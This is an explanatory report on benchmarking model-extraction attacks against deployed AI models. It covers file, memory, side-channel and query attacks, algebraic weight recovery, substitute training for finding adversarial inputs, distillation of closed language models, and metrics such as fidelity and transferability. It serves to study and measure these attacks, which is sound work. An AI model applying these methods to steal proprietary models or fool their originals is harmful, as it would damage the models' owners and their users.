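# Benchmarking how vulnerable deployed AI models are to reverse engineering

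## What does it mean to reverse engineer a deployed model?

Reverse engineering a deployed model means recovering something about it that its owner has not disclosed. Many researchers call this "model stealing" or "model extraction". The undisclosed information may be the architecture (the number, type and order of the model's layers), the weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that the model uses to turn an input into an output), or the behaviour, which an attacker recovers by building a copy that gives the same answers. A model is deployed once people use it, whether inside a phone app, on a chip in a camera or through an online service that charges by the request. Lowd and Meek published the earliest attack of this kind in 2005, against simple classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. Most of the work dates from 2016 onwards, and *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk,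 Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviews more than 100 papers on attacks and defences.

Some attackers want to use the model without fees or daily limits. Others want a copy on which they can work out, undisturbed, which inputs will fool the original. It is hard to say how often either happens outside research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but such a count would not include a copy that someone trained on a service's answers.

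### The parts, and who can see them

In the narrow sense, a model is its architecture and weights. The training recipe consists of the data, the proportions in which the developer mixed them, and the settings of the training run (hyperparameters), such as the batch size. Running the model doesn't require the recipe, but the recipe leaves traces in the weights.

A deployed model runs inside serving software, which prepares the input, runs the model's layers and turns the result into an answer. In chatbots, this software does much more. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists system prompts (instructions that the provider puts in front of the user's text), filters, web search, knowledge bases and hidden reasoning steps among the things that may stand between a language model and its user. An outsider sees only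 the combined output of the model and the software. If the provider has added a calculator, for example, the answers to arithmetic questions partly reflect the calculator, and a substitute model (the attacker's own model, trained to behave like the target) will imitate the model and calculator together.

All of this runs on ordinary processors, graphics processors (GPUs), reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) or accelerators built for neural networks. The choice of hardware can change the outputs, and it largely determines what information leaks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes leakage through timing, power draw, electromagnetic emissions, cache use and memory traffic. Finally, deployed models differ in their interfaces. An image classifier may return a probability for every class or only the winning label, a chatbot may return only text, and some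 providers also let customers fine-tune the model.

An owner can keep any of these parts secret without keeping the others secret. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) makes this point about training code, inference code (the code that runs the trained model), weights and training data. The maker of a phone app gives every customer the model's weights, perhaps encrypted, while a cloud provider gives customers only the model's answers.

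### What attackers are after

The least an attacker can try to recover is a single property of the model. The attack in *CSI Neural Network* (2018) worked on small microcontrollers and recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer (the layer width), and the activation function. It also went well beyond single properties by recovering the weights. A layer width is of little use by itself, but many attacks on the weights assume a known architecture, so it can make sense to recover the architecture first.

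An attacker may instead want a working copy, which need not resemble the target internally. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish attackers who want a substitute that does the task as well as the target from those who want one that gives the same answers, including the mistakes. Both can use a different architecture or even a different class of model.

Exact weights bring the behaviour with them, and for simple models an attacker can get them by algebra. Take logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squashes the sum into a probability:

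$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Anyone who sees $p$ can compute $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$, so every query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. With $d$ features there are $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitably chosen queries are enough to solve for them. Oliynyk and colleagues report that such equation-solving attacks need one to four queries per parameter, depending on the type of model. The method requires an interface that returns probabilities, because a label alone gives no such equation. It is also harder to apply to large models. Even at one query per weight, a language model with a billion weights would take a billion queries, and stacked non-linear layers do not produce equations this simple.

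Attackers may want more from a language model than from other kinds of model. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the model's functionality, its training data or its prompts.

### Four routes to the model

*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks on models that run on phones and other devices into four groups, according to where the attacker gets in: app-based, device-based, communication-based and model-based. The table below uses plainer names based on what the attacker reads.

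| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | How far it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| File attack (app-based) | The app's package, often from a public store | The whole model, unless the owner encrypted or obfuscated the file | Thousands of apps |
| Memory attack (device-based) | A device running the app, and knowledge of how the software lays out a model in memory | The whole model, even from an encrypted file | One app at a time, with much manual work |
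| Side-channel attack (communication-based) | A probe on the device, or a program sharing its hardware | Mostly the architecture, sometimes weights | One machine at a time |
| Query attack (model-based) | The inputs and outputs | A substitute model, or exact parameters if the target is small and simple | Any model that answers, limited by the number of queries |

Attackers can extract a model from memory because software generally has to decrypt the model before using it. Nayan and colleagues describe one such attack that obtained models with three layers of encryption. The attacker has to make the app load the model, which may mean registering an account first.

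Side-channel attacks are the most varied group. Some attackers hold a probe to the chip, while others rent space on the same cloud server and measure slowdowns in their own program's memory accesses. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers with only software access, through cache or timing, can extract only the architecture, and that extracting the weights requires hardware access. The surveys differ somewhat on Cache Telepathy, a well-known cache attack. Mohammadi and colleagues say it recovers a network's architecture and parameters, whereas both Nayan and colleagues and Oliynyk and colleagues list it under architecture only. By "parameters", Mohammadi and colleagues probably mean structural settings such as filter sizes, and reading the word as weights would greatly overstate what the attack recovers.

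To show how the routes relate, Nayan and colleagues imagine a health app that diagnoses skin cancer and other conditions on the phone itself. An attacker downloads the app and unpacks it, but the defender has encrypted the model file. She runs the app and searches the phone's memory for the decrypted copy, but the defender has confined the model to a trusted execution environment, an area that other programs cannot read. She then monitors the traffic between that area and the rest of the phone, and the defender shuffles it at random. Finally, she queries the model and trains a substitute on its answers, and the defender starts giving misleading answers to some queries.

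The story is invented, and a real attacker need not take the routes in that order. Attackers can also combine routes, as Yu and colleagues did when they inferred a network's architecture from its electromagnetic emissions and then trained a substitute through queries. The story illustrates that protection on one route is little evidence of protection on another. An app can encrypt its model file perfectly and still leave the model exposed in memory, and a benchmark that runs only file attacks would give that app a perfect score. Two attackers can also both report success but have obtained different things, since file and memory attacks recover the original model, side channels yield a reconstruction, and queries yield an imitation trained on the model's answers.

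### Open weights, open software, open hardware

In this report, an open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download. A closed model is one whose weights the owner withholds, so outsiders can use it only through a service or a locked product. An encrypted model inside a phone app counts as closed, even though the file is stored on users' phones.

Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source. Meta releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence, with inference code but no training code, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies them as open-weight rather than open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of open software, requires owners to release weights, code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, all under open licences, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration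 in Open Source AI* (2025). *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that this definition does not require owners to publish the full data. *Puro-2B* (2026) uses the term "open-recipe" for releases that aim to let others inspect and reproduce the training run as well.

A model's software can be public even when its weights are not. According to *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), an open-source licence covers the code that defines the architecture but not the weights, because they are data. Public software can help an attacker. Memory attacks work best on models built with well-known frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, because the attacker can look up how these frameworks store a model. Several cache attacks work by monitoring calls to mathematical libraries that the target shares with other programs.

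Documented hardware is the scarcest of the three. According to Michaelov and colleagues, providers of closed models rarely if ever disclose hardware details. Even a model with downloadable weights may run on a chip whose internal design only the manufacturer knows. The chip can also be the target of reverse engineering. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (2025) concerns the settings of the accelerator rather than those of the model. A test described as "on an open system" could involve any of the three kinds of openness, so the description needs clarifying.

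### What is left to find in an open-weight model

Even when a model's weights are public, the training recipe usually remains to be reverse engineered. Wang and Gong showed how to recover one training setting, the regularisation strength $\lambda$, which controls how hard training penalises complicated solutions. Training minimises $L(w)+\lambda R(w)$, where $L$ is the error and $R$ is the penalty. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so the trained weights satisfy $\nabla L(w)+\lambda\nabla R(w)\approx 0$, and someone who has the weights and the training data can solve for $\lambda$.

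Recovering the data themselves is harder. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then selects the documents from a large public text collection that best account for the change. Training on the selected documents gave a score of 80% on a news-classification task, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. The method thus finds data that have a similar effect in training, but not necessarily the data the developer used.

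*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates only the share of each kind of text in the fine-tuning data. The method does not have the model's intermediate training checkpoints, so it blends the base and fine-tuned weights instead, $\tilde\theta_t=(1-\alpha_t)\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha_t\theta_{\text{tuned}}$, with $\alpha_t$ rising from near 0 to near 1. At each blend, it measures how strongly sample texts of each kind would push the model towards its final weights, then converts those scores into estimated shares. The researchers fine-tuned the models themselves on 40 known mixtures per dataset, so they could check the estimates. The average error per share was as low as 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, two small and old language models, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares. The kinds of text were the classes of labelled datasets, and the method assumes that the analyst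 can sample from the same source as the developer, so it is far from being able to reconstruct the training mix of a commercial chatbot.

Open-weight models can also serve as stand-in targets. A researcher puts one behind a restricted interface, lets the attacker see only what a customer of a closed service would see, and then checks the attacker's reconstruction against the true weights. The researcher could not make this check on a real closed model without access to its weights. Testing a query attack only requires withholding the stand-in's weights and architecture, but for a side-channel attack the model must also run on the kind of chip in question, with realistic noise from other programs. A bare model behind an interface lacks the filters, prompts and tools that Michaelov and colleagues describe, so the researcher must either build equivalents or accept that the test covers only the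 model and not the product.

### Three questions for a benchmark

Someone benchmarking a set of attacks on a set of models might want to know which attack is stronger, which model is more exposed, or how exposed deployed models are as a population. People easily confuse these questions, and each requires a different sample.

To compare attacks fairly, every attack must get the same targets, the same access and the same query budget (the most queries it may use). Stand-ins work well as targets, even if they aren't typical of models on the market, as long as they vary enough that an attack's win doesn't depend on one architecture. The targets must also stay the same throughout, which closed services do not guarantee. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Comparing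 an attack run in March with one run in June would have been of little use.

To compare models rather than attacks, a benchmark keeps the attacks fixed and tests the models that somebody wants to rank, each as its owner deploys it, including its defences. Stand-ins are a poor substitute because the ranking may depend on the parts they leave out. The threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can do and wants, and the attacks have to cover every route it allows. For example, a phone model with an unprotected file is far more exposed than a cloud model to someone who downloads apps, but the order could reverse for someone who only sends queries. Even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on exposure, because a model that resists every attack in the set may fall to one outside it.

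Estimating what share of deployed models is vulnerable requires a sample that represents the models in use, but one crude attack may be enough. Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android app packages, found some 16,500 models in them, and tried a file attack, which succeeded on 48.81% of the models. Many apps ship identical models, and among the roughly 3,000 distinct ones, the attack succeeded on 33.83%. The first figure describes the copies in circulation, and the second describes the models that developers made. Weighting by downloads would give a third figure, closer to what users face. All of these figures are limited to file attacks on Android apps, and there is no app store from which to draw a similar sample of models behind online services.

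## When has an attack succeeded?

A file attack either yields the model or it doesn't, so Nayan and colleagues could calculate a success rate for Android apps by counting. A query attack always yields something, because anyone can train a substitute model on a target's answers, so it is harder to decide how good the substitute must be, and at what, for the attack to count as a success. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) separated the goals an attacker might have. From hardest to easiest, these are to obtain identical weights, a model that behaves identically on every possible input (functional equivalence), a model that usually gives the same answers (fidelity), or a model that does the task well (accuracy). Researchers still have no common measure of success. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk,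 Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 attack papers and found no measure that all of them reported.

### Right answers and same answers

Write $f(x)$ for the target's answer to an input $x$, $\hat f(x)$ for the substitute's answer, and $y$ for the correct one. On $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big)\qquad \text{Fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big)$$

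The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so both formulas count matches and divide by the number of inputs. Accuracy compares the substitute's outputs with the correct answers, and fidelity compares them with the target's outputs.

Suppose a target gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right, and two attacks produce substitutes A and B.

| Substitute | Correct answers | Same answer as the target | Target's 100 mistakes repeated |
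|---|---|---|---|
| A | 880 | 860 | 0 to 40 |
| B | 850 | 930 | 80 to 90 |

A is more accurate (88% to 85%), but B has higher fidelity (93% to 86%). The last column follows from the other two. B has only 850 correct answers, so at least 80 of its 930 agreements with the target must be on wrong answers. By similar counting, A repeats at most 40 of the target's mistakes. Someone who wants to sell a rival service should prefer A, since customers want correct answers, while someone looking for inputs that fool the target should probably prefer B. Jagielski and colleagues call these motives theft and reconnaissance, and they point out that the two goals conflict whenever the target is imperfect. For example, a substitute that answered all 1,000 inputs correctly would have a fidelity of exactly 90%.

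A's three-point lead in accuracy is also less certain than B's seven-point lead in fidelity. With 1,000 inputs, the difference between two accuracy scores of this size has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points (treating the scores as independent), so A's lead could be partly due to chance, which is very unlikely for B's.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs the tester chooses. Jagielski and colleagues define it as the probability that the two outputs are similar when the input comes from some chosen distribution $\mathcal{D}_F$:

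$$\Pr_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_F}\big[S(\hat f(x),f(x))\big]$$

Here $S$ is a similarity function, which the researcher also has to choose. They used label agreement, which counts two outputs as matching if both models rank the same class first. A target that is 51% sure of "cat" and a substitute that is 99% sure of it count as a perfect match. That is good enough for a thief who only needs labels, but not for someone trying to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, because that attack relies on the target's confidence. The right distribution also depends on the attacker's goal. Ordinary photographs are the right test for a thief, and slightly altered ones for someone who plans to use them to fool the target.

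An attack can succeed without reaching 100% fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the target's complete training data and hyperparameters, yet the best replica reached a fidelity of only 93.4%. That figure comes from one experimental setting and doesn't carry over to other tasks, but it makes B's 93% look better than the seven-point shortfall suggests.

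### Agreement on every input

Functional equivalence is the limit of fidelity:

$$\hat f(x)=f(x)\quad\text{for every possible input } x$$

A substitute that meets this condition has a fidelity of 100% on any distribution and under any similarity function, but no practical amount of testing can establish the condition for networks in general. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that return zero almost everywhere. With ordinary 8-bit pixels, which take 256 values, a network only 12 neurons wide can give a non-zero output on at most one input in $256^4$, or about 4.3 billion. A substitute that always returns zero would then almost certainly score 100% on a million random test inputs, although the attacker has learned nothing about the one region where the target's output is non-zero.

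Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking two networks for equivalence is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so no known method is fast in all cases. Real networks may be much easier to check than the worst cases. Still, an attacker who claims functional equivalence has to argue from how the attack works, as Jagielski and colleagues do for their recovery of two-layer networks, because testing alone can only bound the rate of disagreement. If 1,000 inputs drawn at random from some distribution produce no disagreement, the true rate on that distribution could still be about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and the test gives no information about other inputs.

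### Inputs that fool both models

An attacker can use the substitute for practice. She takes an input, alters it slightly until the substitute changes its answer, and then tries the altered input on the target. Transferability is the share of such inputs that fool the target as well. For $M$ inputs $x_j$ with altered versions $x'_j$ that already fool the substitute,

$$\text{Transferability}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x'_j)\neq f(x_j)\big)$$

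The choice of $M$ is easy to get wrong. Suppose the attacker alters 100 inputs, 50 of them fool the substitute, and 20 of those 50 also fool the target. Transferability is 20 out of 50, or 40%. A researcher who divides by all 100 attempts gets 20%. Oliynyk and colleagues write the condition as an implication (if the input fools the substitute, then it fools the target). Applying that to all 100 attempts would give 70%, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. They avoid this error by defining $x'$ as an input that fools the substitute, but a benchmark should state that restriction explicitly.

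A bigger problem is that papers differ in how far they let the attacker alter the input. Oliynyk and colleagues collected the settings of 12 papers that report transferability and found limits from 0.01 to 0.90. For these methods, the limit normally applies to each pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At 0.01, a pixel can move by about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image, which nobody would notice. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey rectangle. If the target's answer changes because the image is now a grey rectangle, the researcher learns nothing about whether the substitute resembles the target. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that the size of the alteration may affect the scores even more than the stealing method does.

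The papers also differ in how they search for the alteration. Most use the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes a single step in the direction that most increases the model's error, or Projected Gradient Descent, which takes many smaller steps. Five of the 12 list Projected Gradient Descent with a limit of 0.03 among their settings, so those five could be compared with each other if they also match in the number and size of the steps, the dataset and the target. Transferability is still the most direct measure for an attacker who wants to fool the target, and it works well within one benchmark if every substitute is tested with the same search method and limit. It would help to report how often random noise of the same size fools the target, since only the excess over that rate is due to the substitute.

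### Recovered properties and weights

Side-channel attacks often recover a number, such as a layer width, and for these the usual measure is relative error:

$$\text{Relative error}=\frac{|\hat p-p|}{|p|}$$

where $p$ is the true value and $\hat p$ is the attacker's estimate. An attacker who estimates a layer of 512 neurons at 480 is off by 6.25%. Relative error is a poor fit for settings that developers vary by factors of ten, like the regularisation strength $\lambda$. If the true $\lambda$ is 0.01, an estimate of 0.001 has an error of 90% and an estimate of 0.1 has an error of 900%, though both are wrong by the same factor. Using $|\log_{10}(\hat p/p)|$ instead gives 1 in both cases. For a property with no numerical scale, like the type of activation function, the attacker is simply right or wrong. Even then a hit rate means little by itself, because someone who always guesses the most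 popular activation function will often be right.

For recovered weights, one can ask whether every weight lies within some tolerance $\tau$ of the true one:

$$\max_i|\hat\theta_i-\theta_i|\le\tau$$

A file or memory attack should pass with $\tau=0$, since it copies the deployed weights. Query attacks are harder to judge, because different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a neuron that computes $3\cdot\text{ReLU}(2x)$ and one that computes $1.5\cdot\text{ReLU}(4x)$ give the same output for every $x$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Yet a direct comparison of their weights would put one weight off by 100% and the other by 50%. Attackers also can't recover the order of the neurons within a layer from outputs, and ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Jagielski and colleagues therefore call exact extraction a strawman for attackers who see only inputs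 and outputs. At best, these attackers can find one of the networks equivalent to the deployed one.

A fair test of exactness must put the neurons of both networks in matching order and on a common scale before comparing weights. Otherwise, a benchmark could count a perfect attack as a failure. The benchmark should also state how closely the weights must match, because the direct weight recovery by Jagielski and colleagues required a target that returned its outputs in double precision (about 16 significant digits), far more than most services return.

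### What could the attacker have built anyway?

All of the measures so far can flatter an attack, because an attacker who never touched the target would also score above zero. What the target contributed is the difference

$$\text{Gain}=s(\text{with the target})-s(\text{without the target})$$

where $s$ is any of the scores above, and both attempts have the same starting model, data, computing power and skill. If substitute A's 88% accuracy came from an attacker who could have reached 87% with public data, the attack was worth one point.

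Fidelity needs this baseline just as much. Two models that learned the same task independently will agree most of the time because both are usually right. If their accuracies are 90% and 88% and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 79% of inputs. In practice the figure would be higher, because models tend to get the same hard cases wrong. Substitute A's 86% agreement is therefore weak evidence that A copied anything, while B's 93% is much stronger evidence because B repeats at least 80 of the target's mistakes.

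A benchmark can also report the fraction of the gap between baseline and target that an attack closed, $(s-b)/(t-b)$, where $s$ is the attack's score, $b$ is the baseline and $t$ is the target. By this measure, the training-data recovery by Morris and colleagues closed 15 of the 23 points between randomly chosen documents and the expert benchmark, or about 65%. The ratio becomes erratic when baseline and target are close together, so reporting all three scores is safer.

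The baseline matters most for language models, where attackers usually start from a capable open-weight model and fine-tune it on the target's answers. AI developers call this distillation, with the target as "teacher" and the substitute as "student". According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker gets and partly on the computing power available to train it. Distillation can hide how much a developer's own work contributed to a model. *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for later-stage training of language models at ByteDance, gave this as a reason for avoiding distillation. He said in a talk that adding a lot of distilled data quickly raises a model's scores, and the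 team can then hardly tell how good its earlier training was. Outsiders who test the finished model have the same difficulty.

A missing baseline can make an attack look more successful than it was. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, and found a clear improvement in financial reasoning. They then trained a model on its own outputs, and it reached the same score. Without that second run, the whole improvement would have looked like something taken from DeepSeek. The study comes from CTGT, a company that released its own finance model alongside it, so an independent replication would be welcome.

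Some analysts try to estimate the same counterfactual for a whole industry. The ChinaTalk article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6–7 months behind American ones, and would be about 13–14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' lead. The difference includes the value of published ideas, proven efficiency tricks and espionage as well as distillation, so it does not measure the value of distillation alone.

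### From style to skill

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), for a while the best-known result on copying language models, examined open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. These models picked up ChatGPT's style, persona and way of following instructions, but fell well short of it in factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. The conclusion at the time was that a strong base model protects its owner's lead against imitators.

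That no longer holds as a general rule. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the visible outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the summaries of its reasoning that OpenAI's interface returns. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a set of multi-step tasks in simulated apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It gained skill in the same areas where the 2023 imitations disappointed. The comparison with 2023 is loose, because the base models, targets and training data have all changed, and the 2026 study trained for particular kinds of task rather than general conversation.

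The starting scores of 7% and 3% are also too low a baseline, because they describe a student that had no further training. Kopiczko and colleagues provide a better baseline by training the same student with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that anyone can run, as the teacher. That student reached 18% on AppWorld when trained on the teacher's actions alone, and 35% when short summaries of the teacher's reasoning were added. An attacker could therefore have reached 35% without using a closed model. Measured against that baseline, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 13 points, rather than the 41 suggested by the before-and-after scores. The two runs may differ in more than the teacher, so 13 is a rough estimate, but it is closer to what a benchmark of the closed model's exposure should report.

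The student's training method also affects the result. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam et al., 2026) argues for evaluating with an adaptive student that gives more weight to the most valuable examples. With a student that weights all examples equally, an evaluator may conclude that a target's outputs reveal little, when a better student would have learned more from them. The baseline needs the same care, or the measured gain will partly reflect a difference in the researcher's effort.

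OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026 alongside a before-and-after test of its safeguards, describes an internal study of which outputs are worth protecting. The study compared two student models that started from the same pretrained model. One learned from what users normally see (final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools). The other also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model produces on the way to an answer and that OpenAI hides. The training tasks were programming and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI wanted to know how much additional cyber capability the traces would transfer.

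After the first round of fine-tuning, the student with the traces usually did better. Both students then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report, says that after reinforcement learning the student with the traces led only at the largest computation budget tested, and the other student led at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says the advantage persisted at higher budgets but omits the reversal at lower ones. OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. The results partly support this, though less than a lead at every budget would have, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

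Holding the starting model fixed lets the researchers attribute the difference between the students to the traces. But both students learned from the teacher, so the comparison can't show how capable the same model would have become without it. The comparison also shows that which student is better may depend on how much computation the tester allows each one per task.

### What replaces label agreement?

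An image classifier picks one label from a list, so a tester can easily see whether two models agree. Chatbots write text, and two correct answers rarely match word for word. A test that required exact matches would therefore reject nearly every copy. Comparing wording more loosely is not much better, because "The dose is 5 mg" and "The dose is 50 mg" share four of their five words but would have very different consequences. Similar wording also doesn't show where a model learned it. In The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, researchers who found striking similarities between Kimi K3 and two closed American models caution that this "cannot causally establish distillation".

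In the 2023 imitation study, crowd workers had trouble telling the imitations from ChatGPT, even though tests showed clear differences in ability, because a confident style is easier to notice than a factual error. A language model acting as the judge might be misled in the same way, so a benchmark would have to check it against questions with known answers.

Task scores like those Kopiczko and colleagues report are much harder to inflate, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. But a task score is a form of accuracy and can fail to measure fidelity at all. Two models that each solve 48 of 100 tasks might solve the same 48, or they might have no solved task in common, in which case their results would match only on the four tasks that both failed. Recording results task by task fixes this without extra testing.

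For questions with short answers, the tester can extract the final answer from each response and compare those, which is close to measuring label agreement. Shared wrong answers are the most informative, for the same reason that B's repeated mistakes were. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the target doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose it answers a question with X 80% of the time and with Y 20% of the time. Two separate runs of the target agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, so a perfect copy would also score 68%. A cruder substitute that always answers X would score higher, at 80%.

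The way out is to ask each question many times and compare how often each answer comes up:

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\big|\hat p(a\mid x_i)-p(a\mid x_i)\big|$$

Here $p(a\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the target gives answer $a$ to question $x_i$, and $\hat p$ is the same probability for the substitute. The distance $D$ is 0 when the models behave identically and 1 when they never give the same answer. In the example, the perfect copy gets 0 and the crude substitute gets 0.2, so $D$ correctly ranks the perfect copy as closer to the target. Repeating each question multiplies the number of test queries, and with few repeats even a perfect copy will show some distance by chance. If the interface returns the probability of each next word and both models divide text into the same units, the tester can compare those probabilities directly and needs fewer queries.

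Task scores and short answers don't measure traits such as what a model refuses to discuss. To test for censorship, Yu and colleagues used four judges and 76 pairs of prompts, each with a question on a topic sensitive in China and a matched control. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 45 points more censored on the sensitive questions than on the controls, while the students trained on it stayed at the level of the American base model. The students were good copies in financial reasoning but showed no sign of copying the censorship, so a tester who measured only one of the two would have misjudged how much the attack had copied.

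## Which query attacks can fairly be compared with each other?

To compare two query attacks fairly, a reader needs to know what data each attacker had and which model outputs she could see, as well as the score she reached. A fidelity of 90% is impressive if the attacker had to find her own pictures and saw only labels, but much less so if she had half of the target's training data and saw the probability of every class.

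### From queries to a substitute

Most query attacks follow the same steps. The attacker collects inputs, such as photographs or questions, and doesn't need to know the correct answers. She sends them to the target and records the outputs. After $B$ queries she has $B$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and an output $f(x_i)$, and she trains her own model on them by adjusting its weights $\theta$ to minimise

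$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell\big(\hat f_\theta(x_i),\,f(x_i)\big)$$

where the loss $\ell$ grows as the two outputs move apart. This is ordinary supervised training, except that the target supplies the labels, including the wrong ones. If the target mistakes a wolf for a dog, the attacker trains her substitute to do the same.

In some attacks, the attacker chooses queries in rounds. She uses part of the budget on random inputs, trains a first substitute, and uses it to choose the next queries. In active learning, she picks inputs on which the substitute has low confidence, because the target's answers to those should improve it most. In adversarial augmentation, she alters inputs until the substitute's answer changes, then queries the target with the altered versions. Attacks on language models follow the same steps with text.

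### What the attacker starts with

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on attacking image classifiers and distinguished four levels of data an attacker might have. Suppose the target sorts small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. The best-equipped attacker has original data, which come from the same distribution as the target's training set. Problem-domain data are other photographs of the same kinds of animals and vehicles, and non-problem-domain data are photographs of something else. A data-free attacker has no real images and must generate images to train the substitute model. Most attacks with real images used at most one query per image in the target's training set, whereas data-free attacks with millions of queries used at least 100 per image.

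The target may return labels or probabilities, and some services add an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that influenced the answer. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports that probabilities produced better substitutes than labels in every paper that tested both. The size of the advantage varies widely. Among the attacks it lists on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Gong and colleagues gained 2.4 points of fidelity from probabilities with 10,000 queries, and Pal and colleagues gained 13 with the same number. With 100,000 queries, Atli and colleagues gained almost 35 points of accuracy.

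An attacker who knows the target's architecture can use it for her substitute. She can also start from a model pre-trained on a large public dataset such as ImageNet, and may then need fewer queries to learn the task. Zhang and colleagues found that substitutes did much worse without pre-training. But their pre-training data overlapped with the target's training data, which may account for part of the benefit.

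A larger query budget gives the substitute model more examples to learn from, but an attack allowed 50,000 queries may stop improving after 20,000. A paper that reports only the budget can therefore make an attack look less efficient than it is.

### Twenty-four cases

Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks into 24 cases by four levels of data, three kinds of output (labels, probabilities, and explanations or gradients), and whether the substitute has the target's architecture. They leave out the query budget because they treat the number of queries as a measure of the attack's efficiency. They also leave out pre-training, although they consider it important, because 29 of the 47 papers don't mention whether the substitute was pre-trained.

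The largest case combines non-problem-domain data, labels only and a different architecture. It holds at most 11 papers, and for two of those the architecture is unclear. Six cases, a quarter of the total, are empty, and more than half contain three papers or fewer. At least five of the six empty cases are among the eight with explanations. For labels and probabilities, researchers have covered nearly every case, though often with only one or two papers. Problem-domain data are the least studied kind, even though Oliynyk and colleagues think they may be the most practical choice for attacking an image classifier.

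The boundaries between the cases are partly a matter of judgement. Few papers define their threat model explicitly, so Oliynyk and colleagues inferred most of the assumptions from the experiments. They also had to decide whether an attacker has original data or merely similar data when a researcher trains the target on half of a dataset and gives the attacker the other half, and they classified it as original.

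*ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) provides some support for that choice. It presents a tool for testing image classifiers against four types of attack. Three try to learn about the training data, and the fourth is a query attack in which the attacker knows the architecture and sees probabilities. Attackers who had part of the training set did not do significantly better than those who had other data from the same distribution.

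The data-free cases are harder to justify. Oliynyk and colleagues count an attack as data-free if the substitute model trains only on generated images, even if the image generator learned from real photographs. This puts an attacker with a good public image generator in the same case as one who has to build a generator from nothing, although the first is in a much better position.

### Do both attackers need to know the same things?

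Oliynyk and colleagues argue that comparing two attacks is in principle only meaningful within one case, because an attacker's knowledge shapes her method. Much of a data-free attack consists of generating useful inputs, so supplying real photographs would remove the part its designers wanted to test. If a data-free attack scored below an attack with original data, the difference might mostly reflect the value of the data. The rule is a sensible default for reading published results, but two attacks in the same case aren't always comparable, and some useful comparisons cross cases.

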